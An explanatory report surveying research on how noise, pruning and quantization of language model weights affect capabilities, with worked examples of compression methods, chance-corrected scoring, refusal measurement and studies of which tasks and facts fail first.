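# Which learned behaviours break first when a language model's weights are damaged

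## What does it mean to degrade a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Degrading a model means changing those numbers for some reason other than improving its behaviour. Engineers routinely round the weights or remove some of them so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. Researchers also damage models deliberately, adding random noise or switching parts off to see what fails.

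In this report, "damage" covers noise, pruning (setting weights to zero or removing whole parts), quantization (storing each weight as one of a few allowed values), and the side effects of editing a fact that the model has learned. The dose is the amount of damage, such as the strength of the noise or the number of bits kept for each weight. A damaged model usually still works in part. It may write fluent English and name the capital of France but get sums wrong, fail to follow the format a user asked for, or answer a request that it would earlier have declined. Published studies disagree about which of these behaviours fails first, but they have also damaged the weights in quite different ways.

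### Inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that most damage experiments use. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "she" can include information about a name in the previous sentence. The MLP block processes each token separately. One weight matrix turns the token's list into thousands of intermediate values, called neurons, then a simple function damps some of them, and a second matrix turns the result back into a list of the original length. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many MLP blocks and sends each token through only a few.

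Activations are the numbers that come out of these steps. The weights are the same for every prompt, while the activations change with every token. Each block adds its output to the token's list without overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a more elaborate design, with several parallel streams and learned mixing between them. A model can lose a whole layer and still write sentences partly because the next layer receives the same sum as before, minus the lost layer's contribution.

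### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which was 32 to 33 trillion tokens for the two DeepSeek-V4 models. Grammar and factual knowledge come mainly from this stage, as do stereotypes and misconceptions in the text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that meet some criterion. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to match them all.

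Following instructions, refusing harmful requests and speaking as an assistant with a name and a maker come mainly from post-training. Reasoning comes from both pretraining and post-training, since a pretrained model can already solve some multi-step problems and reinforcement learning makes it much better at them. Fairness and truthfulness also depend on both stages, because post-training discourages habits learned in pretraining. Whatever a model learned last, from the least data, might break first, but this is a guess about how training stores behaviours, and the order of training isn't enough to confirm it.

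### Random damage

The simplest methods damage weights at random, regardless of what the weights do. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) applied four kinds of random damage to eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, repeating each with three random seeds.

The Gaussian noise added to each weight was a random number drawn from a bell curve. The curve's width was the standard deviation of that weight's matrix multiplied by a chosen factor. If a matrix has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the factor is 0.1, a typical weight moves by about 0.002. The scaling matters because some matrices hold much larger numbers than others, so a fixed amount of noise would badly damage some and barely change others.

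Random zeroing sets a randomly chosen fraction of the entries in every matrix to zero. Neuron ablation zeroes the output weights of a fraction of the MLP neurons, so those neurons still activate but have no effect. Layer removal deletes randomly chosen layers other than the first and last, and the residual stream passes directly from each remaining layer to the next.

### Pruning

Engineers who prune a model want to remove weights that matter little. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, assuming they contribute almost nothing, but a weight's contribution also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 adds 5 to the output, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1 adds only 0.5, yet magnitude pruning would remove the first. Inputs this uneven are normal in language models, where a few activations can be about a hundred times larger than the rest. *SparseGPT*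 (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, only up to 10% of weights removed, and that accuracy collapsed completely beyond 30%.

Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, corrects for this directly. It runs a small sample of text through the model, called calibration text, and records how large each input to a layer tends to be. Each weight then gets a score:

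score = |weight| × size of its input over the calibration text

Wanda zeroes the lowest-scoring share of the weights in each row of the matrix, where a row holds all the weights that feed one output. It leaves the other weights unchanged, then moves on to the next layer and measures that layer's inputs with the earlier layers already pruned.

SparseGPT also uses calibration text, but after zeroing a weight it adjusts the weights further along the same row to make up for the lost contribution. It works through each matrix column by column. It estimates the error from removing a weight w as w²/h, where h is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of a matrix recording how the layer's inputs vary together. When another input rises and falls with the one whose weight is removed, h is large and the estimated error is small, because the other input's weight can be adjusted to compensate.

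Removing half of a model's weights can leave it nearly intact or badly damaged, depending on the pruning method, the model's size and the pattern of removal. Sun and colleagues found that removing half the weights from LLaMA-7B reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, but only to 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. In the 65-billion-weight model, Wanda lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Some hardware can exploit zeros only in a regular pattern, such as two in every four consecutive weights. With that stricter pattern, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 48.5% under Wanda.

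### Quantization

Developers usually train and publish models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding a weight to 4 bits leaves it only sixteen possible values. Software rounds neighbouring weights in small groups, and each group has its own scale.

Suppose the largest magnitude in a group is 0.70, and the group is stored with levels placed symmetrically around zero. The codes run from −7 to 7 (one of the sixteen goes unused), so the step between levels is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. A weight of 0.23 is 2.3 steps from zero, so it rounds to 2 steps and the model uses 0.20. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero. If the group also contains a weight of 2.10, the step grows to 0.30, the 0.23 rounds to 0.30, and every weight with a magnitude below 0.15 becomes zero. Groups are kept small because one outlier makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. Using fewer bits makes the rounding coarser in every group. With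 2 bits and the original maximum of 0.70, the only symmetric levels are −0.70, 0 and 0.70, so the 0.23 becomes zero.

This is round-to-nearest quantization. A common variant, which Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) set out in *QUASAR*, spaces the levels evenly between a group's minimum and maximum, with no symmetry around zero. For b bits:

step s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)
code q = (w − min) / s, rounded to a whole number
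stored weight = s × q + min

The scales take up space too. In the builds Kaya (2026) tested for *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a "4-bit" format used 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32. Newer hardware formats such as MXFP4 and NVFP4 store weights as small floating-point numbers, whose levels are closer together near zero. The two largest levels are 4 and 6, and *Four Over Six* (2025) reports that scaling a group's largest value to 4 often gives less error than scaling it to 6.

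More sophisticated methods keep the same levels but change how weights are rounded to them. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) uses the same repair idea as SparseGPT: it rounds one column, then adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel the error. It could reduce a 175-billion-weight model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours. *AWQ* (2023) introduced activation-aware weight quantization, which protects the weights that matter most. As *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes it, the method uses activations on calibration text to find the important channels, multiplies their weights by a factor, and then rounds. Dividing the matching activations by the same factor keeps the product unchanged. In the example above, doubling 0.23 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.50. Because the matching activation is halved, the rounded weight acts as 0.25, an error of 0.02 instead of the 0.03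 from plain rounding.

The format most people encounter at home is GGUF, the file type of the open-source program llama.cpp. Its "K-quants" round weights in blocks and mix precisions, giving more bits to sensitive parts such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. Q4_K_M is one such mix, and Q2_K, the smallest common one, averages about 2.6 bits per weight. Whoever makes the file can add an importance matrix, a record of activations on calibration text that the software uses to decide which rounding errors to avoid. This optional step can determine whether a model works at all. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) rebuilt a 3-billion-weight coding model at three low-bit levels where it had solved none of 164 programming problems. With an importance matrix and no other changes, it solved between 76 and 113.

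Bit counts, like pruning percentages, only loosely predict how much a model is harmed. Kaya compared plain rounding with AWQ on Qwen2.5-3B, both at 4.5 bits per weight, and measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's own replies. Log-probability per token fell by 0.144 with plain rounding and by 0.080 with AWQ. The GPTQ build of the same model failed.

### What the damage is aimed at

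Noise, random zeroing, magnitude pruning and plain rounding need no calibration text. Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ, AWQ and importance matrices do, and they normally use a general sample of web pages or encyclopedia articles. All of these methods count as untargeted damage because nobody chooses which behaviour to damage. Calibration text can still affect which abilities survive, because the method tries to preserve whatever the text exercises. *GSQ* (2026) compressed most of the trillion-weight model Kimi-K2.5 to 2 bits, using calibration text that was mostly mathematics and code. Scores held up or rose on mathematics and coding tests but fell on graduate-level science questions, which the paper attributes partly to the calibration text. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that calibration suited to reasoning improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50%. Two studies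 that use the same compression method can therefore preserve different abilities if their calibration text differs.

Targeted damage starts from a hypothesis about where one behaviour is located in the model. A researcher might switch off a single attention head, or remove a direction in the activations that seems to control refusal, and then check whether only that behaviour fails. Editing one stored fact is a similar method. Researchers use these experiments to locate a behaviour, whereas they use untargeted damage to measure how much general damage it can withstand. A behaviour may be robust to one kind of damage and fragile under the other.

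### Compressed copies in everyday use

Degraded weights matter outside the laboratory because chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model that developers tested, as Kaya points out, and often a third party made the copy with a single command. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted more than 200,000 GGUF builds on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For several of the models that Singh and colleagues tested, Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, downloads a 4-bit copy (Q4_K_M) by default. For a newer model, Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide lists copies at every size from 1 bit (about 10 GB) to 8 bits (about 40 GB).

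These are counts of files and don't measure shares of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, warns that automated systems inflate download figures, especially for small models. Still, the files get little checking. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library and found seven that were useless for programming, all low-bit copies of small models. Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether the copies worked.

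Uneven loss is harder to notice than a broken file, because the usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. Singh and colleagues found two 2-bit models whose perplexity had worsened by nearly the same amount, 45% and 48%, but one had lost 4% of its correct definitions of rare words and the other 44%.

Developers have meanwhile begun to build low precision in from the start. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while it learns, so that training can compensate for the rounding. By late 2026 this is ordinary practice among makers of open models, though far from universal:

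- OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with weights already in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, according to NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025).
- *DeepSeek-V4* used 4-bit quantization-aware training for its expert weights during post-training.
- Google published such checkpoints for the whole Gemma 4 family in June, as Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* (2026) announced.
- In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* described Inkling 2 Small, whose expert layers ran at 4 bits in the forward pass from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The company knows of no larger model trained that way.

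"Damage" is the wrong word when a developer releases only 4-bit weights, because users have no higher-precision original to compare them with. Where an original does exist, quantization-aware training narrows the gap between it and the 4-bit version but doesn't close it. Counathe and colleagues produced a 4-bit version of one Gemma 4 model that scored 1.8 points higher on average than Google's own. Most of the evidence on fragile behaviours concerns the older practice of rounding or pruning a model after it has been trained.

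### The behaviours and how researchers test them

Most comparisons use benchmarks from a common set. von Rad and colleagues used more than 40 datasets, many of them from TrustLLM, a collection of reliability tests. Kaya used several standard refusal datasets.

| Behaviour | What the test asks of the model | Common tests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Pick or write the answer to an exam or trivia question | MMLU, ARC, SciQ |
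| Reasoning | Work through several steps to a final answer | GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond |
| Instruction following | Obey explicit constraints on the reply | IFBench |
| Refusal | Decline harmful requests, plain or disguised | WildJailbreak, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer |
| Over-refusal | Answer harmless requests that look dangerous | XSTest, harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
| Fairness | Avoid stereotyped answers about social groups | BBQ, StereoSet |
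| Truthfulness | Resist misconceptions, invention and flattery | TruthfulQA, HaluEval |
| Grasp of its own situation | Describe its own role, abilities and limits | TrustLLM's awareness questions |

The behaviours also differ in how they are scored. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer or a final number, but identifying a refusal means judging the whole reply, which researchers usually leave to another language model. A damaged model may also produce gibberish, which neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it, so Kaya labelled incoherent replies separately. Raw scores can't be compared directly across the table, because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and nothing on open ones. A refusal rate can also stay steady while many individual prompts switch from refusal to compliance or back.

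## How can the fragility of two behaviours be compared fairly?

Suppose that damage lowers a model's score from 65% to 45% on a test with four options per question, and from 60% to 36% on a maths test with written answers. Guessing alone earns about 25% on the four-option test, so the model has lost 20 of the 40 points it had above chance, or half. Guessing earns almost nothing on the maths test, so the model has lost 24 of 60 points there, or 40%. Performance on the four-option test is therefore more fragile by this measure, even though the maths score fell by more points.

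### Correcting for guesses

Wang and Bagci put different tests on one scale with a chance-corrected score:

c(d) = (a(d) − k) / (a(0) − k)

Here d is the dose of damage, a(d) is the accuracy at that dose, a(0) is the accuracy of the undamaged model, and k is the accuracy expected from guessing. The score is 1 for the undamaged model and 0 for a model that can only guess.

| Test | a(0) | a(d) | k | Points lost | c(d) |
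|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 65% | 45% | 25% | 20 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Written maths | 60% | 36% | 0% | 24 | 36/60 = 0.60 |

The ranking reverses, and the maths turns out to be the sturdier of the two.

Choosing k is easy when software picks the most probable option, since k is then 1 divided by the number of options. It is harder when the model has to write the letter of its choice, because a badly damaged model may write no letter and score below chance. Wang and Bagci cite an earlier quantization study in which adding five worked examples to the prompt raised a 2-bit model's score from 3.7% to 26.1% on MMLU, a four-option exam. Guessing would score about 25%, so the examples may only have got the model to write a letter again.

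Wang and Bagci kept k at 1 divided by the number of options when the model wrote its answer as a letter, then repeated their analysis with k at zero for everything the model wrote. Most of their results held, but their finding that choosing an answer survives more damage than writing one held in only five of eight models, short of the seven they had required in advance.

The correction is also unreliable when the starting score is close to chance. A model that starts at 30% on a four-option test is only 5 points above guessing, so each point it loses, even through bad luck, removes a fifth of its corrected score. Wang and Bagci left out any test on which the undamaged model scored less than 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which is 55% on a four-option test.

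### Answer formats and scoring rules

Many multiple-choice benchmarks take the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For a written answer, the model has to produce the right text token by token. If a study finds that knowledge is robust on a multiple-choice exam and reasoning is fragile on written maths, the difference could come from the format or the subject, and correcting for chance can't separate the two. A fair comparison has to use the same questions in both formats or test both behaviours in a single format.

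Scoring rules cause a similar problem. Strict scoring rejects a correct answer in a broken template, such as one with a missing bracket, while content-only scoring accepts it. When Wang and Bagci had models write each answer twice with a comma between, the measured loss was 2.0 to 2.3 times as large under strict scoring as under content-only scoring, at doses that roughly halved the score. The two rules agreed on bare answers. Content-only scoring can be too generous, since it may accept a rambling reply that happens to contain the right word. Strict scoring suits a study of instruction following but not a study of knowledge.

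### Published rankings on a common footing

Wang and Bagci re-examined 20 studies of capability loss, most of them about damage to weights. They could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared only tests of the same format.

Correcting for guessing can reverse which of two behaviours looks more fragile. Du and colleagues tested longer prompts, which can lower a model's performance without changing its weights. Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of written maths problems, and 20.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. As a share of its score above chance, however, it lost 48% on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. These figures imply that its MMLU score started only about 29 points above chance.

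In a study of 3-bit weights by Li and colleagues, GSM8K again looked worse than MMLU, and the correction narrowed the gap but didn't close it at any model size. The corrected losses on GSM8K and MMLU were 42% and 38% in a 7-billion-weight model, 34% and 17% at 13 billion, and 14% and 10% at 70 billion. The model wrote its GSM8K answers but only ranked options on MMLU, so the remaining gap could come from the writing rather than the maths.

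Gromov and colleagues' result on layer removal held up when MMLU, like GSM8K, required written reasoning. With a fifth of the layers removed, GSM8K accuracy fell from 50.0% to 10.6%, while MMLU accuracy held steady with or without written reasoning. The need to write therefore can't explain the collapse in maths.

Wang and Bagci's audit is imperfect because they read some values off graphs, with errors of up to three points, and had their own ranking to defend. A ranking that shrinks may still be correct. But nine out of 13 is a poor record, and a ranking based on raw points deserves little weight until somebody has recalculated it.

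### Matching the dose

The damage to a 4-bit copy of a model and the damage to a half-pruned copy have no common unit. If facts survive in the 4-bit copy and reasoning fails in the pruned one, the pruned copy may simply be more damaged. Wang and Bagci adjusted the strength of each method until the average corrected score on a separate set of questions fell to fixed levels, from 0.95 down to 0.08. They could then compare what different methods had destroyed at a similar overall drop in score.

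Another approach needs no test scores. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, ran the original and the damaged model over the same text and compared their probabilities for each next token using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the damaged model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. Felicio measured 802 altered copies of 19 models, made in nine ways that included rounding, pruning, noise and layer removal. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies.

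Compression reports more often give KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the original model's probabilities and the compressed model's, weighted by the original's. KL figures from different reports don't compare well because they are averaged over tokens, which hides how the damage is spread. For small damage, KL grows with the square of the change in the model's outputs, while the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to that change. Estimating changed tokens therefore requires the square root of each token's KL, not just the average KL. If four tokens have an average KL of 0.04 and the damage is even, each has a root of 0.2. If all the damage is in one token, that token has a KL of 0.16 and a root of 0.4, so the average root over the four is 0.1. The second case should have about half as many changed tokens, though the reported KL is the same. Maths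 text resembles the second case, because a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

Felicio compared pairs of copies, taken from different models and texts, whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL ranked the pairs in the wrong order in 11% of cases and total variation in 1%. Total variation is less dependable on program code, where the ratio fell below one for two of three models Felicio tested later. It also counts every changed token equally, however much the change matters.

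### Answers that change in both directions

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy stayed within 2% of the original across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The gains nearly match the losses, even though a wrong answer on a four-option question can also change to either of two other wrong ones. This happens because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. When Llama 2 70B was right on MMLU, its first choice led its second by 0.758 in probability on average, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

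At those rates, a model that had 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If 21 of those 53 become correct, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. In Kaya's terms, the shift (the net change in the rate) is −0.9 points, and the churn (the share of questions whose outcome changed) is 5.1%.

Dutta and colleagues proposed such flips as a measure of how far a compressed model has departed from the original. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, objected that flips also occur with no damage. Rerunning an undamaged Llama 3.1 8B flipped 1.3% of its scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of additions changes. The flip rate also barely differed between two altered versions, only one of which got worse. An 8-bit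 copy flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, while a version with the original weights but 8-bit storage for the attention blocks' record of earlier tokens flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

Their alternative is a version of McNemar's test, which ignores the answers that stayed the same and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With 30 losses and 21 gains on 1,000 questions, the result is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce at least that many losses about 13% of the time. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, that probability falls below one in 10,000. On some 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.3 points. They also saw a 4-bit model with 70 billion weights fall from 57% to 18%. They attributed this mainly to a bug in the serving software, since the same file did much better in another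 program.

### Counting refusals

A refusal rate has no obvious baseline for a wrecked model, because a model that writes gibberish refuses nothing, while one stuck on "I can't help with that" refuses everything. Saying that a model kept 80% of its refusals and 60% of its maths therefore compares figures on different scales. A refusal rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests that the model declines. If both rates fall together, the model has become more compliant in general and may be no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

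The refusal rate also depends on how incoherent replies are counted. Out of 100 harmful requests, say a damaged model refuses 60, helps with 20 and answers 20 incoherently. Its refusal rate is 60% if only clear refusals count, 75% if the incoherent replies are left out, and 80% if every unhelpful reply counts as a refusal. Unless incoherent replies are reported separately, a model can appear to become safer as damage makes it less coherent. Kaya labels these replies separately and counts both full and partial compliance as harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which measures refusals in six languages, similarly has an "unusable" label.

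The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies that matched, 93% were refusals, but the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly. Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

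Damage can make phrase matching less reliable at detecting refusals by changing how a model words them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models and found that those with the largest refusal losses also opened their refusals in more varied ways. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, keyword matching and an AI judge (another language model) gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

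AI judges disagree with one another too, mainly about replies that neither refuse outright nor fully help. Kadadekar's two judges gave the same label to 89.9% of 11,470 items. They often disagreed over harmful content with disclaimers, which one judged more strictly. They agreed on 91% of replies to plainly harmful requests but only 74% of answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a small change in measured truthfulness is harder to trust than an equal change in refusal. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), alternative judges matched the main ones on 85–91% of labels for compliance with harmful requests and 94–95% of labels for refusal of harmless ones.

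Judges can agree and still be wrong, and Kadadekar had no human labels to check them against. Kaya did, but was the only annotator. For one model, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap came from a limit of 128 tokens, which cut many replies off just as they began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content appeared in it, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it. A judge that makes the same mistakes before and after damage will mostly understate the change. Mistakes that depend on a reply's length or style are a bigger problem, because damage can alter both.

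### The 8-bit baseline

Even with a perfect judge, some outcomes would change after harmless rounding. Kaya measured how many by making 8-bit copies of three small chat models. The copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals. Rerunning the original weights of two of the models reproduced every reply word for word. Only 7–35% of the 8-bit copies' replies were identical to the originals, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The overall rates changed by about one percentage point, within sampling error.

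These models always chose the most probable next token, so a tiny change in the probabilities could change one early word and, with it, the rest of the reply. Kaya had also started each reply with a few compliant words, which left many replies close to the line between helping and refusing. The 8-bit copy shows how much churn to expect in that setting when rounding doesn't change the overall rate. At 4 bits, churn was about twice as high, at 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%.

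Most deployed chat models pick tokens partly at random, which also causes churn. With random sampling, two runs of the undamaged Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy.

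## Do abilities fail in the same order whatever the damage?

Tasks with short answers fail in much the same order under noise, pruning and, within a single model, quantization. The main evidence comes from Wang and Bagci, who damaged eight models in seven ways and tracked 16 tasks, none of which tested refusal, as each model got worse. The order was much less consistent between models quantized with GPTQ and on tasks that need long answers.

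### The experiment

Four of the seven kinds of damage were random (noise, zeroing, neuron ablation and layer removal) and three were compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ). The models were Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. All eight came out in 2024, and none is a mixture of experts or was trained to reason at length before answering.

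A program generated six of the tasks: adding two, three or four two-digit numbers, naming a country's capital, finding a code in a list of twelve, and copying a six-letter nonsense word. The other ten came from public benchmarks. Five test science or general knowledge: SciQ, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and two parts of MMLU, one on maths and physics and the other on history, nutrition, geography and psychology. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, and CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande test common sense. Each task had 300 questions, each asked in four answer formats, and the format affected fragility as much as the choice of task did.

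Wang and Bagci preregistered most of their tests, fixing each prediction and its pass mark before collecting the relevant measurements. Some later tests reused outputs from earlier ones, and they labelled other analyses as exploratory. Preregistration matters here because patterns could easily appear by chance among more than 1,100 damaged versions of the models, scored on 16 tasks in four formats.

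### Separating strength from fragility

The analysis rests on a simple formula for the chance-corrected score, which is 1 for the undamaged model and 0 for guessing:

c(d) = exp(−n × h(d))

Here h is the strength of the damage at dose d and is the same for every task. The task's fragility, n, is the same at every dose. Suppose task A has a fragility of 0.5 and task B has a fragility of 2.

| Strength h | Score on task A (n = 0.5) | Score on task B (n = 2) |
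|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Task B is four times as fragile as task A, so B's score is always A's score to the fourth power. If the fragilities are the same for noise and pruning, both kinds of damage should produce the same pairs of scores. A copy that scores 0.70 on task A should score about 0.24 on task B, whether it was damaged by noise or by pruning, and regardless of how much damage it took to reach that score.

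Mathematicians call this a rank-one model, because the logarithm of every score is a product of one number for the task and one for the dose. For a single language model and a single kind of damage, it accounted for 70–95% of the variation in those logarithms. Wang and Bagci also gave each task and format one fragility for all seven kinds of damage. That version accounted for 72–82% of the variation, depending on the language model, compared with typical values of 84–91% when each kind of damage had its own fragilities. Most of the pattern is therefore common to all seven kinds of damage.

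### How closely the orders agreed

Wang and Bagci compared two kinds of damage by splitting each fragility into a part due to the task and a part due to the answer format, then correlating the task parts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks' relative fragilities followed the same pattern under both kinds of damage, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

Abilities failed in a similar order under any two kinds of random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.90. This agreement is striking because noise changes every weight slightly, while layer removal deletes whole blocks. Some of the remaining difference was due to chance, since single runs of the same kind of damage with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.88. Single runs of two different kinds had a correlation of 0.78. The 0.90 is higher than both because it averages over seeds.

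Tasks also failed in a similar order under compression. The median correlation between a model's task order under Wanda, SparseGPT or GPTQ and its order under random damage was 0.875. A few very robust or very fragile tasks can produce a high correlation even if the rest are in random order, so Wang and Bagci removed the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. The correlation fell to 0.73, still far above chance, since shuffling the task labels rarely produced a correlation above 0.18.

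Different models also lost their abilities in similar orders. Under the same kind of random damage, the median correlation between models was between 0.83 and 0.91. The order may be less consistent in larger models. In the Qwen family, agreement between the orders from different random damage fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.91 at 7 billion and 0.76 at 14 billion, then recovered at 32 billion. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

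The pattern is much weaker for individual questions. Among questions a model originally got right, those it still answered correctly after one kind of random damage were only slightly more likely than the others to be answered correctly after another kind (median correlation 0.26). Changing the random seed had nearly as large an effect as changing the kind of damage, so whether a model can still answer a particular question depends in large part on chance.

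### From robust to fragile

Naming capital cities was among the most robust tasks in every model, and at least four of the six program-generated tasks were robust. MMLU questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology were more fragile than the average task.

Naming capital cities and answering MMLU's history questions both count as factual recall, but the capitals fail late and the history questions fail early. Wang and Bagci argue that this difference explains some of the disagreement between studies over whether facts fail early or late. Knowledge will appear to withstand damage well in a study that tests only well-known facts.

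### Answer margins

The two kinds of recall differ in their answer margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer in the undamaged model. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Lyon 0.03, the right answer is 20 times as probable and the margin is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and the closest wrong one 0.30, the margin is only about 0.3. The model is right in both cases, but a much smaller change in the probabilities would make it wrong in the second.

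The capitals task had one of the four largest average margins in every model, while the MMLU knowledge questions had middling ones. Across all the tasks, those with larger margins tended to be less fragile in all eight models, with correlations between log margin and log fragility ranging from −0.62 to −0.85. This was an exploratory analysis of data that Wang and Bagci had already seen, so it is weaker evidence than the agreement between types of damage.

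Accuracy does not measure this difference. Two tasks can both start at 95% accuracy even though one has narrower margins and is therefore closer to failing.

### Common answers and rare answers

Margins help explain why one task survives more damage than another. Within a task, how often the answer occurs in pretraining text also matters. The developers of these models don't disclose their training data, so Wang and Bagci used Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, as a stand-in. They counted how often each of 78 countries appears with its capital. Then, for each fact the undamaged model got right, they measured how often damaged copies still got it right.

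Common facts tended to survive longer. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ answers, and it was positive in every model for both tasks. The correlation was only 0.08 in the code-finding task, where the answers are in the prompt, which suggests that common facts don't survive longer merely because common words are easier to write.

Well-known countries often have well-known capitals, so a further analysis separated the effects of the country's frequency and the capital's. The capital's frequency still correlated with the capital's survival when the country's frequency was held constant, at 0.48 to 0.70 depending on the model. The country's frequency showed no consistent correlation with survival once the capital's frequency was held constant (−0.22 to 0.18).

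A likely reason is that the question already contains the country's name, so the model has to produce only the capital. Asked about Australia, it has to choose Canberra over better-known cities such as Sydney, and Australia's fame doesn't help with that. Consistent with this, when a damaged model named the wrong capital from the set, that capital was more common in the training text than the right one in at least 62% of cases. However, these mix-ups made up only 2–11% of the wrong answers.

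Frequency and margin don't fully determine which facts survive. The capitals and SciQ answers that survived random damage also tended to survive compression, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 for the three methods. With frequency and margin held constant, the correlations were still between 0.51 and 0.63, so some facts evidently survive better than others for reasons that nobody has yet measured.

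### Famous subjects and obscure ones

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with 11 methods, then asked them questions about famous, moderately known and obscure subjects. Mild compression preserved knowledge of all three groups at similar rates. Under heavier compression, the models were still most accurate about famous subjects, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those than on less famous ones.

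The two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by how famous the subject was, but fame had no consistent effect of its own on whether models still recalled capitals after damage. They also divided each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before, without limiting the comparison to facts the model originally knew. Some correct answers about obscure people are default guesses that happen to be right, such as "politician" for an occupation, and a damaged model may keep giving them.

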